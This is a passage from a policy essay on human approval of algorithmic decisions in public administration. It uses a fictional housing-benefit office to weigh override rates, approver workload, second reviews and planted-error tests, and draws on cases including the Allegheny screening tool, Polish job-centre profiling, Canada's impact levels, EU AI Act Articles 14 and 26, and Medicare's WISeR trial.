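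An accurate system needs few overrides, but a low override rate still limits how many errors officials can have corrected. Suppose a tenth of the 10,500 refusals recommended in the housing-benefit office, or 1,050, are wrong. An approver who changed 0.58 per cent of the recommendations would change 61 a year. Even if every change was correct, 989 wrong refusals would go out.

Good profiles are an unlikely explanation for the rate in Poland, since the national audit office later judged the profiling ineffective. The advisers' power to object had little to do with the scheme's end in 2019, which came after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a proper basis in statute for the data it collected.

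### Hotline staff who noticed wrong scores

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

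That fault let researchers see whether people notice wrong scores in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. The tool had changed how staff decided, so they were paying attention to it. But they followed its recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

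Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. If staff had always followed the algorithm, the share of reports sent for investigation would have differed by 20 per cent between Black and white children. With their actual decisions, the difference was 9 per cent. Staff said in interviews that they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for what they knew the tool did badly. The effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller difference does not prove that each override was right.

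These staff most likely did better than the participants in the European experiment because they had information of their own. They could compare the caller's account with the family's records. But access to information isn't enough, since the Polish advisers could have asked the job seeker in front of them anything. Officials also need time to use the information, and they must be able to disagree without fearing for their standing.

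### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as protection against bad algorithms. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". His argument against them runs as follows:

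1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a human oversees each decision.
2. This protects people only if the overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones and act on the difference.
3. Overseers cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed systems look acceptable, and it moves the blame for their errors from agency heads and suppliers to front-line staff.

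Governments impose this condition, but people dispute whether overseers have the ability it depends on. Green cites London police who believed a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The European experiment and the Polish job centres fit his view.

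The hotline staff are an exception to the third step, as Green acknowledges, and the Dutch experiments count against any general claim that people defer to machines. The third step is false if it means that officials never correct a system well, but the evidence strongly supports the weaker claim that nobody can take their ability to do so for granted. Green needs only the weaker claim for his proposal, because he wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they adopt a system.

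Green's evidence for the fourth step mostly concerns how institutions defend themselves. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to change sentences if it does. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion".

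These examples show institutions using oversight as an excuse. It is harder to know whether they would have given up the systems without it. The Polish government could also point to its advisers, yet its scheme lasted only five years. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after which the police chief blamed his investigators, although he had admitted that the facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. One case cannot show how common this is, but the incentive to blame the person closest to the decision is clear.

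Green also argues that a system can be unjust even when its outputs are accurate. Better approvers would not fix this, because oversight corrects individual outputs. If the office's model selected everyone with irregular wages for extra checks, cleaners would still wait longer than clerks, even if an approver decided each case perfectly.

### When an approver improves on the model

Defenders of approval gates can reply that we learn little about good gates from badly designed ones. Green partly agrees. He considers some measures promising, such as having officials make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but calls it an open question how much these can help. He wants agencies to run laboratory tests of how people and the algorithm work together, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will use it, and to keep monitoring after launch.

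Such tests are still not standard. Green found no policy that required them in advance. Yorke analysed 37 current UK and EU documents and reports that they call for testing and oversight but do not consistently cover how outputs reach a reviewer.

A test should count both the wrong refusals an approver accepts and the right ones they overturn. The table compares some imaginary approvers, assuming that 1,050 of the earlier 10,500 recommended refusals are wrong and 9,450 are right.

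| Approver | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model decides | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Changes 0.58 per cent of cases, always rightly | 989 | 0 | 989 |
| Overturns 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 4 per cent of right ones | 420 | 378 | 798 |
| Overturns 30 per cent of wrong refusals and 8 per cent of right ones | 735 | 756 | 1,491 |

The last two approvers override about equally often, in 9.6 and 10.2 per cent of cases, but one removes a quarter of all errors and the other increases them by more than 40 per cent. A regulator looking only at the override rate could not tell them apart. Because right refusals are nine times as common as wrong ones in this example, an approver reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. Her task gets harder as the model improves, because the ratio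 she must exceed rises.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but the tenant may lose her home through a wrong refusal, while a wrong grant costs the city some money. If a wrong refusal does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong grant, even the worst approver in the table is better than none. The office has to choose openly how much more weight to give wrong refusals, because whether human approval is judged to help can depend on that choice.

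Defenders also say that people catch different kinds of errors from those a machine makes. This is true where people know something the system does not, as the hotline staff did. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Similarly, the combination tended to beat the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than it where the AI outperformed people.

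For the housing-benefit office, that suggests keeping human approvers for cases where they have an advantage over the model. An approver who can read weekly payslips will probably improve on the model's recommendation for tenants with irregular wages. She has less to add when a tenant has one employer and a fixed salary that the tax authority confirms, and she might only introduce mistakes.

It is just as important to compare the results with those of unaided officials, since they made the decisions before the office bought the model. They also make mistakes, and they differ from one another in ways an applicant cannot predict. Imperfect human review of a model's recommendations may still improve on their decisions, but the office cannot assume it will. In the European experiment, professionals with a model did no better than those without one. An office with that result would have paid for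 a system without gaining any accuracy.

Some people would want a human to decide even if it didn't affect accuracy, because a person can listen to the tenant and be held accountable for the refusal. This is a serious reason to keep human approvers, but it doesn't justify an approval step in which they approve 42 refusals with one click.

### Automating only favourable decisions

An office can avoid part of the problem by letting the system grant claims but requiring a person to make every refusal. Canada's immigration department has done something similar with some visitor visas since 2018. Its model can find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application.

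The main argument for this split is that the two errors do unequal harm. The split also puts officials' time where they can prevent the most damage. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 160 applications would take 40 hours a day, compared with 10.5 hours for the 42 recommended refusals. Green's position is compatible with this approach. He thinks primarily or solely algorithmic decisions may be appropriate if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Granting a claim from a tenant with a fixed salary and a verified rent comes close to meeting those conditions.

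"Favourable" has to mean that the applicant gets everything she asked for. A smaller award is a partial refusal, so a person should decide it. If 30 of the 118 remaining applications a day led to a reduced award, reviewing them would take another seven and a half hours. Automatic grants still need the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

The split works less well where one person's gain is another's loss. A building permit for one owner may reduce the daylight in a neighbour's home. When a city has ten flats and a hundred applicants, every automatic offer moves someone else down the list, much as choosing one applicant in the European experiment meant rejecting the other. Housing benefit avoids this problem as long as the budget can cover everyone who qualifies.

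Fast grants can be unfair to those who don't get them. If a model recognises only steady salaries, salaried tenants will get their money overnight while those with irregular pay, such as some cleaners, wait for an official, so the office should compare waiting times between groups. The office may also reclaim a mistaken grant after the tenant has spent it on rent. The city could agree not to reclaim overpayments caused by its own errors, unless the tenant knew or should have known that the amount was wrong.

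## Designing the approval step

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of UK organisations using AI reported that people check its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not show what the reviewers saw, how long they had or what happened when they disagreed with the system. An office decides these things when it designs its approval step.

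The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026 lists measures for almost every part of the approval step's design. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote it so that those institutions could assess themselves. The checklist cites no trials of the individual measures, so the evidence for most of them is indirect, and some are supported only by a plausible argument.

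### Which decisions need an approver

Canada's federal government uses a system's impact level to determine whether a human must make the decision. Departments work out the level with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The level depends on the percentage of those points the system scores.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
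|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact; reversible and brief | System or human |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact; probably reversible and short-term | System or human |
| III | 51–75% | High impact; hard to reverse and ongoing | Human only |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact; irreversible and perpetual | Human only |

The last column follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring. Human involvement still increases at higher levels, according to the government's October 2025 page on the questionnaire.

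On the wording of the levels, refusing a tenant housing benefit is a Level III decision, so a human has to make it. It may look like Level II because the office can pay the missing money later, but unpaid rent can lead to eviction, and a back payment does not return the tenant's flat.

The score is a less reliable guide than the wording. Questions about the system's data carry up to 55 points and questions about its impact only 52, so two equally harmful systems can be assigned different levels because one uses more sensitive data. A department that can't answer a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so missing information can also lower the level.

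Departments also answer 41 questions about how they manage the risks, worth up to 75 points. If they reach 80 per cent of those points, the Government of Canada deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent and falls in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 80.75 points, or 48 per cent, which puts it in Level II and allows fully automated decisions. Careful consultation and clean data may well reduce errors, but they do not make a decision such as an eviction easier to reverse.

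The level applies to the whole automation project, but in a benefits office the same system may recommend both a harmless full grant and a refusal that causes someone to lose her home. A city could avoid this problem by basing the approval requirement on the outcome, so that an official must approve every adverse decision, whatever the system's score. The requirement should also cover claims that the office closes as incomplete, because the tenant gets no money in that case either, and a busy office might otherwise close doubtful claims to avoid reviewing them.

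### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

In the EU, high-risk systems will also have to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which starts to apply to benefit systems in December 2027. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the article as a duty to design and develop these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

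The people who oversee an AI system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They also need the means to disregard or override an output and to interrupt the system.

These abilities correspond to features on the approver's screen. A note warns the approver that the model handles irregular wages badly. The recommendation appears with the income figure it is based on. One button lets her reject the recommendation, and another lets her raise an alarm about the system. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but it does not by itself require an official to approve each refusal.

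A good screen does not help an approver who has only 90 seconds for each case. Article 26 therefore requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under Article 27, some organisations must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and describe their oversight arrangements in that assessment. DLA Piper advises buyers to test a supplier's claims about explanations and override functions against how their own staff will work.

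Canada requires training courses for staff who work with Level III systems. At Level IV, the courses must be recurring, with proof that staff have completed them. The EDPS wants exercises built around known failures, and wants the oversight procedure reviewed whenever the system changes. An approver who has learned to look for one kind of error may look in the wrong place after an update. The trial with Pakistani doctors suggests that training alone is a weak safeguard.

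### What the approver sees first

Suppose the tenant's last six payslips show 1,400, 1,550, 1,300, 1,450, 2,150 and 1,350, and the income limit is 1,800 a month. Her average is 1,533, so she qualifies. The model has used the 2,150 from March and recommends refusal.

If the approver's screen opens with "refuse" and a score of 0.81, she will probably open the March payslip, find 2,150 and consider the recommendation confirmed. The office could instead show her the application and all six payslips first and ask her to enter the monthly income she would use. The screen would show the recommendation and the model's income figure of 2,150 only after she had entered her own figure of 1,533, so she could see at once how her assessment differs from the model's.

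Green regards this kind of preliminary judgement as promising but unproven. It takes longer, and an approver in a hurry can defeat it by typing in the figure from the top payslip. But it does leave evidence. If an approver's preliminary figures are close to the payslips and her final decisions still follow the model, the office knows that the recommendation is changing her mind.

The EDPS also wants the screen to show a plain-language summary of the system's reasoning and a confidence score. Both can mislead, since explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in Selten's study, and confidence scores varied widely between almost equally accurate set-ups in Yorke's. An office should leave out the confidence score until it has checked such scores against past cases.

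The EDPS says that sensitive data should be hidden from approvers unless they strictly need it, to limit the risk to people's privacy. In one of the Dutch experiments, participants followed advice because it fit a stereotype, and hiding a tenant's nationality might also make that harder for approvers to do. But approvers must still see some sensitive facts, such as a disability that entitles the tenant to a larger award.

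### How long a case may take

At an average of 12 minutes a case, reviewing the 42 recommended refusals of a normal day takes 8.4 hours. Two approvers can split the work, taking 21 cases and a little over four hours each. But a file with one employer and a fixed salary may take five minutes, while one like the tenant's may take 25.

The EDPS recommends limiting the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other duties during review. For high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, it also recommends mandatory rest periods. These measures are meant to keep the last file of the day from getting less attention than the first. The experience of Polish job centres, where advisers were short of time, offers some indirect support for them. No source gives a number of cases above which quality drops, so the office has to find its own limit by comparing how many errors approvers catch early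 and late in a shift.

An office that caps how many cases each approver reviews a day needs a rule for the cases over the cap. If it lowers the model's threshold and the daily list grows from 42 to 80, two approvers with a cap of 21 each will leave 38 cases undecided. The worst option is to send those refusals automatically. If the cases wait, tenants who qualify fall behind with their rent, so the office might make provisional payments after a fixed number of days, borrow reviewers from another team, or raise the threshold again.

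A maximum workload is more useful than a minimum review time. If the "approve" button is disabled for three minutes, the approver can open the file and do other work while she waits.

### How friction steers the outcome

An approval screen can push officials towards one answer by making the other take more work. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In a freedom-of-information decision of November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office quoted the ministry's description of the tool, in which business rules include or exclude certain conditions and produce a recommendation about which immigration action officials might consider next. The Home Office said this lets staff spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next record to deal with.

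Officials reportedly had to give reasons for rejecting one of IPIC's recommendations but not for accepting one. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025 and drawing on documents the Home Office disclosed, supports this only in general terms. Its public summary does not describe the rule on reasons, but refers to unclear guidance and "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International argues that some of the resulting decisions may be solely automated. These are one party's claims, and the summary reports no ruling on them.

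Whatever the details of IPIC, such a rule can discourage approvers from rejecting recommendations. Suppose an approver in the housing-benefit office can confirm a refusal with one click but must write for eight minutes to reject the recommendation. Three rejections in a day take her 24 minutes, long enough to finish two more files. If her manager counts finished files, she has a reason to confirm doubtful refusals. DLA Piper warns that in high-volume work this imbalance can quietly turn a decision-support tool into one that makes the decisions.

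Requiring officials to explain each override helps the office learn where the model fails and makes it harder for an official to favour a friend. Both reasons also apply when an official agrees with the model, because a wrongly confirmed refusal is as informative as a correct override, and an official can harm someone she dislikes by confirming a bad recommendation.

The office could therefore require the same short entry in every case, giving the income figure the approver used and the document it came from. At two minutes each, entries for 10,500 cases would take 350 hours a year, whereas eight-minute explanations of 500 overrides would take about 67. Much of the extra time would go to work the office must do anyway, because it owes every tenant it refuses a statement of reasons. It owes nobody an explanation for paying a benefit in full, so a rule that requires reasons only from officials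 who overturn a refusal puts the work in the wrong cases.

Making overrides harder does not always deter staff from questioning a score. Staff at the Allegheny hotline still resisted wrong scores when an override needed a supervisor's approval, but an approver who suspects a less obvious error may not think an override is worth the trouble.

### A second approver and a way to settle disagreement

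The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check a case when the decision, such as withdrawing funds, has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. A second approver is meant to catch what the first overlooked, and how well this works depends on how independent their checks are.

Suppose two approvers each notice 38.5 per cent of wrong refusals when working alone, and either one's objection is enough to stop a refusal. If they make their mistakes independently, both will miss 0.615 × 0.615, or about 38 per cent, of wrong refusals. Of 1,300 wrong refusals, 492 would go out, compared with 800 if there were only one approver. If both trust the same misleading summary, they will miss the same files, and the second approver adds nothing. The real result probably lies between these two cases.

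A colleague who countersigns a finished refusal is in much the same position as an official who approves a machine's draft, so the second approver should not see the first one's decision. She should also form her own view of the income before she sees the model's recommendation.

Two full reviews of every recommended refusal would take 4,200 hours a year. The office could limit the second review to tenants for whom a mistake would be hardest to undo, such as those whose landlord has already started eviction proceedings. With 1,000 such cases, the second reviews would take 200 hours.

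If the two approvers disagree, a third official can decide after seeing the file and both sets of reasons, but not the score. She needs a deadline, and if she misses it, the office should start paying provisionally, since the tenant cannot influence how quickly officials resolve the disagreement. The EDPS asks organisations to document such a tie-break and to record how often reviewers disagree. Frequent disagreement about irregular wages, for example, may show that the office's own rule for averaging them is unclear, which a better model would not fix.

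The EDPS extends the escalation procedure to disagreements between a human and a "high-confidence" system. This is harder to defend for benefit refusals. If approvers have to go to a manager when they reject a recommendation but can close the file when they accept it, escalation adds further friction to rejecting. It also makes an approver's power to reject a recommendation alone depend on the system's confidence score. It would be better to let the approver's decision stand and check a random sample of overrides and confirmations afterwards.

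### Who may halt the system

When an approver finds the same mistake in several files, the model may be at fault. Correcting those files is not enough, because colleagues may be approving the same mistake in others. The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

In the housing-benefit office, any approver could be allowed to suspend recommended refusals for the rest of the working day. A named manager would then review the files and decide whether to extend the suspension. It makes sense to let many people stop the refusals but only a few restart them, because an unnecessary pause wastes some working hours, while a fault that continues for a month could affect about 880 recommended refusals.

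A pause is realistic only if the office can work without the model. The Canadian directive requires continuity plans for higher-impact systems in case they become unavailable. Deciding every application by hand would take about 40 hours of staff time a day, and managers who have given up those posts will find reasons not to pause the model. Suspending only refusals while continuing to grant clear claims would take much less staff time, provided that the fault does not also affect grants.

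Authority over a running system is separate from the decision to introduce it. In Canada, the higher a system's impact level, the more senior the officials who must approve its introduction.

### Keeping approvers attentive

The EDPS suggests three ways to keep approvers from following the system out of habit. The most informative is to plant errors, which it calls "red team" anomaly injections, and measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

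To build such a test, the office takes a closed case, changes the names and dates, and attaches a recommendation it knows is wrong. The file then appears in the approver's list like any other. The software must block any letter or payment in the case. Staff should know that test files exist, but not which files they are. Some test files should contain correct refusals, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

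If approvers catch 15 errors in 40 planted files, their catch rate is 37.5 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 24 and 53 per cent. If they catch 77 in 200, the range narrows to roughly 32 to 45 per cent. Reviewing 200 test files a year, less than one a day, takes 40 hours, which is a small amount of time for a figure the office can hardly get from its ordinary cases.

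The share of planted errors that approvers catch can still overstate how well the approval step works, because an office can plant only errors it has thought of, and staff may learn to recognise them. If every test file treats someone's best month of earnings as their normal income, approvers may become very good at spotting that mistake but no better at noticing, say, that the model has counted a child's savings as the mother's.

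The EDPS also suggests rotating staff between tasks so that reviewing does not become a habit. This is plausible, but it has a drawback if staff move before they know the work well. An office could have the same official alternate between reviewing refusals, answering tenants' questions and handling complaints. She would stay within the subject and see what happens to people after a refusal.

Finally, the EDPS wants organisations to test periodically how staff decide without the system. These tests maintain the skills staff will need when the system is paused, and give the organisation a baseline. If approvers make as many errors with the system as without it, the system saves time at best. For a fair comparison, the organisation should draw the cases at random and have someone other than the approvers establish the right answers.

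### Contractors who earn from savings

An organisation that follows all this advice can still weaken the approval step by how it pays for the work. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial, which covers selected treatments in six states. CMS runs Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors began accepting requests on 5 January for treatment from 15 January.

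A doctor can request authorisation before treatment, either directly from the contractor or through the company that handles Medicare claims in the region. If the contractor, a technology company, provisionally approves the request, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the denial can be appealed in the normal way, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). A doctor can also skip the request, but then the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

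The companies use AI to review requests and issue initial decisions, and only refusals need human approval. CMS says a licensed clinician must sign off before a company formally denies a request, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In principle, this is the same division of labour that suits a benefits office.

The difference is that CMS pays each contractor a percentage of the savings its reviews produce. DLA Piper (2026) reports the agency's view that this gives companies no reason to refuse too much, because the agency will monitor denials, reduce payments where it finds deficiencies, and can remove a company from the programme. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, obtained agency records showing that the penalty for a low quality score is only 5 to 10 per cent of payment.

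A company that loses the full 10 per cent needs only about 11 per cent more savings to earn as much as before, since 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1. If it can reach that by refusing more requests, the penalty alone will not deter it. The threat of removal or a clinician's professional conscience may, but the payment rule still rewards refusing more.

The early numbers are incomplete. According to a 30 March status report that EFF obtained, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. In Texas, where a different company does the reviews, the Washington Post found that about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review, as reported in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.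 This means that about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later.

That rate of change is far higher than in the Polish job centres, which suggests that the physicians in Texas are doing more than signing and that the first stage rejects many sound requests. Neither percentage shows whether the remaining 16 in every 100 deserved refusal. Patients whose requests succeeded at the second attempt had to wait for it. The Office of Sen. Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* describes longer waits in Washington state, using hospital association data from 16 hospitals there. Cantwell opposes the programme, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses treatment, so these data need independent confirmation.

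To support its approach, CMS cited an earlier scheme in the Federal Register (2025) that required authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys. CMS found no harm to quality of care or access, judging by emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. That result covers only one service, so it does not show how companies behave when AI reviews many kinds of treatment and their income depends on savings.

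Members of Congress complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the trial, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked for decision times, appeal rates and the numbers of requests that companies approved, refused or dismissed, with the main reasons for dismissal. A dismissed request would bypass an approval step that covers only refusals, yet it also leaves the patient without authorisation, just as a claim closed as incomplete leaves the tenant without rent money. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lists a clarification of dismissals among its February changes, made after the trial had begun.

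A city that hires a contractor should pay it per case or for accuracy in an independent sample, regardless of how the cases are decided. The same applies to the city's own staff, because a savings target for the benefits team would also encourage approvers to cut or deny benefits, though less strongly than paying a contractor by outcome.

### What the gate achieves in a year

Earlier calculations assumed that a tenth of the recommended refusals were wrong. Suppose that specialists have since re-examined a large sample, and the office now estimates that 1,300 of the 10,500 are wrong. At 12 minutes each, review takes 2,100 hours a year. The approvers catch 500 of the errors and are assumed never to overturn a correct refusal. The office therefore sends 10,000 refusals, 800 of them wrong.

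A manager then cuts the review time from 12 minutes to three. Review now takes 525 hours, and the catch rate falls from 38.5 to 10 per cent, again by assumption. The last column of the table shows a different office that keeps the 12-minute review and the original catch rate but uses a better model, which makes only 338 wrong recommendations.

| | 12 minutes a case | 3 minutes a case | 12 minutes, better model |
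|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals recommended | 1,300 | 1,300 | 338 |
| Hours of review | 2,100 | 525 | 2,100 |
| Wrong refusals stopped | 500 | 130 | 130 |
| Refusals sent | 10,000 | 10,370 | 10,370 |
| Wrong refusals sent | 800 | 1,170 | 208 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The manager saves 1,575 hours, and 370 more tenants are wrongly refused. Preventing each of those refusals would have taken a little over four hours of extra review. That is probably less time than the office will spend on a contested appeal, and certainly a smaller burden than an eviction is for the tenant.

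An office that watches only its override rate would not notice the difference between the last two columns. In both, approvers change 1.2 per cent of recommendations and the office sends 10,370 refusals, but one office sends more than five times as many wrong refusals as the other. DLA Piper similarly notes that a rate near zero can mean an excellent system or excessive reliance on it.

A higher rate is no more conclusive, because outside this simplified example it can include correct refusals that approvers overturned by mistake.

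To tell these cases apart, the office has to know how many recommendations were wrong. It can plant errors to estimate the catch rate. It can also re-examine a random sample of finished cases. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If the office sampled 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals in the first column, it should find about 80 wrong ones.

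The audit will find all of the roughly 80 wrong refusals in its sample only if the auditors notice more errors than the approvers did. If they spend the same 12 minutes on the same documents and also notice only 38.5 per cent of errors, they will find about 31 and conclude that roughly 310 wrong refusals went out, instead of 800. Auditors need more time and information, for instance from a call to the tenant or her employer.

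The EDPS also warns that if a system often needs human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, its design is deficient and it should not be in production until someone fixes it. This applies to the fictional office, where about one in eight of the model's recommended refusals is wrong. Suppose 900 of the 1,300 errors come from treating a tenant's best month as her usual income. If the office corrected that rule, 400 errors would remain, and approvers with the same catch rate would stop 154 of them. The number of wrong refusals that reach tenants would fall from 800 to 246 with no additional review time.

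## Naming who approves, who answers and who is told

The office will correct the best-month rule only if that is someone's job. The approvers see the mistake in the payslips but cannot change the model, and the team that can never sees the payslips. Offices usually try to solve this kind of problem by making somebody "accountable", but the word can mean holding the legal power to decide, answering for the result, or taking the blame.

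### Power, answerability and blame

When the approver refuses the tenant's claim, she uses a legal power to decide. The programme director, who runs the office, answers for the results. If a councillor asks why the office wrongly refused 800 tenants last year, the director has to explain the errors and put them right, although he decided none of the cases.

An office can settle beforehand who has the power to decide claims and who answers for the results, but it has much less influence over whom a newspaper or anyone else will blame when something goes wrong. They may blame either of those people, or a technician who could not refuse a claim and never had to explain the figures.

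### Why a table gives nobody the power to refuse

Delegated authority is the legal power to decide, which the law gives to an office-holder who then passes it to an official. Suppose a statute gives the city council the power to refuse housing benefit. Councillors cannot read 10,500 files a year, so the council adopts a written scheme of delegation that lets benefits officers of grade 7 and above refuse claims. The approver can refuse the tenant because the scheme covers her post.

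Suppose the office is short of staff, hires a temporary worker at grade 5 and lists him as an approver. He handles 21 recommended refusals a day for 20 days. The scheme does not cover him, however careful and well trained he may be, so up to 420 refusals may lack a legal basis. Depending on the country, the council might be able to ratify them, or the office might have to decide them again.

Listing him in a RACI table would not have helped. Such a table shows who does the work (R), who answers for it (A), who gives advice beforehand (C) and who hears about it afterwards (I). *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), an essay on internal administrative rules in Canadian law, explains that managers can issue instructions to staff by virtue of their position, and that staff who ignore them risk administrative penalties, but that these instructions have no direct legal effect on outsiders. A RACI table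 appears to be an instruction of this kind, although Mabkhout does not discuss one.

The tenant could therefore challenge a refusal if the person who signed it had no delegated authority, but probably not just because the office did not follow its own table. The American rules have a similar limit. Vought states that memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so an applicant probably cannot overturn a refusal just because an agency skipped a signature that the memorandum requires.

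Internal instructions can also restrict officials too much. According to Mabkhout, Canadian courts intervene when officials apply a directive so rigidly that they give up the discretion a statute gave them. A note in the table that approvers must follow every score above 0.9 would be open to challenge on that ground. Even if the benefit rules leave the approver no discretion about the income limit, she still has to establish what the tenant earned.

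### Who signs for the system

The system needs its own approval, separate from the approver's decision about one tenant, because whoever approves the system allows the office to use it, with its known weaknesses, on 40,000 applications a year.

For high-impact AI, Vought requires the individual who accepts the risk to sign an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in the development must look for gaps, and the agency must pass any comments to the person accepting the risk. If the reviewer wrote that the model misreads irregular wages, an official who signed anyway could hardly claim later to have been unaware of the problem.

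Agencies are to place this decision at the lowest appropriate level, preferably with an official who answers for the programme's results. In the housing-benefit office, that would be the programme director. He knows the work and can change the staffing, but he also benefits most from faster processing.

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer cannot delegate this decision. The officer must determine in writing that, for the specific system, following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver must be reported to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertified every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. The second ground is broad enough that an agency with a long backlog could argue that human review impedes critical operations,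 so much depends on whether anyone reads the published summaries and objects.

In the 2023 text of Canada's directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the deputy head, a department's most senior official, to approve a Level III system before it can operate. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Level I and Level II systems need no formal approval, though an assistant deputy minister normally has to complete and publish the impact assessment. The deduction for good risk management can move a system from Level III to Level II, which removes the need for senior approval.

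The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would have closed this gap by requiring the assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also proposed that this official sign a report confirming that the department complies. The government's June 2025 amendment may have brought these proposals, or something like them, into force.

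Canadian departments also need approval from more people than American agencies do to depart from the rules. According to the Government of Canada, the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both approve a request for an exception before it goes to a government-wide review board. An American chief AI officer can grant a waiver and report it afterwards.

The American independent reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, while the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends experts from outside the department and warns that departments that review each other's systems may look biased. The assistant deputy minister receives the reviewers' report and the project leader's response before the system starts. Outside review takes longer (the guide gives one to three months as an example), but a colleague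 of the model team may find it hard to write that the system is not ready.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation using a system to assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not specify the rank of the person who approves the system.

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires federal agencies to designate accountable officials, who answer for how the agency carries out the policy. The second version, in effect since December 2025, also requires an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope. An agency-wide official can make sure the agency keeps a register of its systems, but someone closer to the work has to know, for example, how a housing-benefit model treats wages.

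### A table for the housing-benefit office

The referral threshold in this table is the score above which the system recommends refusal and sends the case to an approver.

| Task | Programme director | Approver | Review officer | Model team | Supplier | Legal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the system | A | C | C | R | C | C |
| Set the referral threshold | A | C | C | R | I | C |
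| Approve a refusal | – | A, R | – | – | – | C |
| Issue the notice | – | A, R | – | – | – | C |
| Decide an internal review | I | I | A, R | I | – | C |
| Carry out the correction | A | R | I | R | I | – |
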